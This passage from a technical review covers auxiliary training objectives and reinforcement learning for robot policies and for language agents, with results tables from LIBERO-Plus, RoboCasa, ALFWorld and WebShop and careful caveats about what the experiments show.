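Reinforcement learning therefore extended the skill to nearby positions, though on average adding demonstrations extended it further. On one of the three tasks, putting a bowl in a drawer, reinforcement learning did better than 50 demonstrations at every distance.

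The researchers then continued the reinforcement learning with objects in varied positions, widening the range from 5 to 10 to 20 cm as the robot improved. This closed most of the gap with the 50-demonstration policy without any new demonstrations, though it required further training and so does not show zero-shot transfer. The large model stayed frozen throughout, so its features and proposed actions must have contained enough information about the new positions for the small network to use. At these distances, the earlier failure seems to have come from how the policy used that information.

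The pretrained features also made the tasks easier to learn. When Kowshik and colleagues replaced them with an image network trained from scratch, learning failed. With general-purpose features from a large vision network, learning succeeded but took far more practice. Pretraining helps considerably with learning a new task, but the resulting policy may still fail when two objects are swapped.

### Auxiliary objectives for robot policies

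A controlled comparison from September 2026 tested whether auxiliary objectives improve robot policies. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, studied policies that predict future images as well as actions. All of them learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the network fixed and added up to three objectives:

- **Video generation** predicts the coming frames, in compressed form, from the current image and the instruction.
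- **Forward dynamics** makes the same prediction but also receives the robot's actions.
- **Inverse dynamics** works out the actions from the current and future frames.

On RoboCasa-GR1, a set of familiar tasks for a simulated humanoid, imitation alone did best, and every auxiliary objective lowered success. The researchers suggest that the extra losses used up capacity the policy needed. On LIBERO-Plus, the results depended on the objective and on when training introduced it:

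| Training | Success on LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77.96% |
| Imitation and video generation | 81.22% |
| All objectives from the start | 77.18% |
| Video generation throughout, dynamics objectives only in the last fifth | 83.15% |

Forward dynamics alone helped only marginally, and inverse dynamics made results slightly worse. Video generation raised success with new camera viewpoints by about 13 points but did not improve success with new layouts or starting poses. Video prediction may train the network to represent a scene in a way that depends less on the viewpoint, but it doesn't supply demonstrations with the target in a different place.

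To explain the effect of timing, Tang and colleagues compared the gradients of the losses. The gradients from inverse dynamics pointed in much the same direction as those from imitation, so inverse dynamics acted like more training on actions. The gradients from video generation and forward dynamics were almost unrelated to those from imitation. The researchers argue that the network can learn shortcuts from dynamics objectives early in training, such as links between actions and outcomes that hold only in the training data, but that introducing these objectives late can refine features already shaped by video generation.

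This explanation is plausible, but the staged schedule also gave the dynamics objectives far less total training, so weighting them less from the start might have worked equally well. Staging brought no similar gain on the familiar tasks, but this contrast with the changed tasks is also uncertain because the two benchmarks use different robots and tasks.

The researchers also compared policies that could use their predicted frames when choosing actions with similar policies that could not. Access to the predictions raised success on LIBERO-Plus by 15 to 16 points and lowered it on the familiar tasks by 2 to 4 points. Adding noise to the predicted frames made little difference, but reversing their order cut success on LIBERO-Plus by 24 to 32 points. Some of the benefit of predicting video can therefore come from using the predictions while acting, as well as from the features that the loss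 produces.

The team also tested video generation on recordings of real robots doing tasks held out from training. The share of predicted action values close to the demonstrator's rose from 49.9% to 51.8%. This supports the simulated result, but no robot carried out the predicted actions.

### Language agents trained with reinforcement learning

Language agents read a description of their surroundings and reply with a command. In *ENVRL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such agents by reinforcement learning in two environments. In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that matches a request.

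These agents receive a reward only at the end of an episode. EnvRL adds two losses that use every step: predicting the next description, and inferring which action led from one description to the next. The weight of both losses falls during training:

λ(t) = ½ λ₀ (1 + cos(πt / T)),

where t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. With a starting weight λ₀ of 0.2, the weight is 0.1 halfway through and zero at the end.

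EnvRL was tested on a small model of 1.5 billion parameters trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models. Averaged over three runs, the success rate on ALFWorld was 77.4% with EnvRL and 72.8% without it. On WebShop it was 67.0% with EnvRL and 56.8% without. The WebShop gain is clearer, since the standard deviations on ALFWorld were about 4 points and the gain there could be due to chance.

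Removing parts of the method gave different results in the two environments:

| Version (1.5 billion parameters, GRPO) | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| With next-description prediction only | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| With action inference only | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| With both, at a constant weight | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| With both, at a falling weight | 77.4% | 67.0% |

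Either loss alone produced most of the gain on WebShop, but neither helped much alone on ALFWorld. Weighting the losses too heavily removed the benefit. With a starting weight of 0.4, the scores were 72.3% and 57.8%, about the same as without the extra losses.

EnvRL's losses work best early in training and then fade, whereas the dynamics objectives for robots worked best late, possibly because the language agent rarely succeeds at first and so has little else to learn from. A robot policy that learns by imitation has a correct action to copy at every step from the beginning. No experiment has compared the two schedules under both kinds of training.

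The main ALFWorld figures come from the standard test tasks. Wang and colleagues also ran a zero-shot test with room layouts and object types that the agents had not seen in training. They repeated both tests with a larger model and with GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that evaluates individual steps more precisely. Each cell shows success without EnvRL, then with it.

| Model and method | Standard test | New rooms and objects |
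|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% → 77.4% | 61.2% → 64.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 86.7% → 91.8% | 75.1% → 78.8% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% → 80.4% | 66.5% → 70.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.8% → 94.5% | 79.2% → 81.8% |

EnvRL improved all four results in the new rooms, by 2.5 to 3.7 points. But success there was still 10 to 13 points lower than on the standard test, and in three of the four cases EnvRL slightly widened that gap. The extra losses made the agents better overall without making them less sensitive to the change. The models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the gains may differ for current agents.

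In a second test, the agent answered questions using a search tool. It trained with reinforcement learning on two sets of questions, and EnvRL improved its results on all five sets it had not trained on, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. The search tool still worked as it had in training.

Neither test changes one factor at a time. ALFWorld's new rooms also contain new types of object, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agents find new rooms or new objects harder, or which of the two the auxiliary losses help with. A counterpart to LIBERO-PRO for language agents would move only the object or change only the task.
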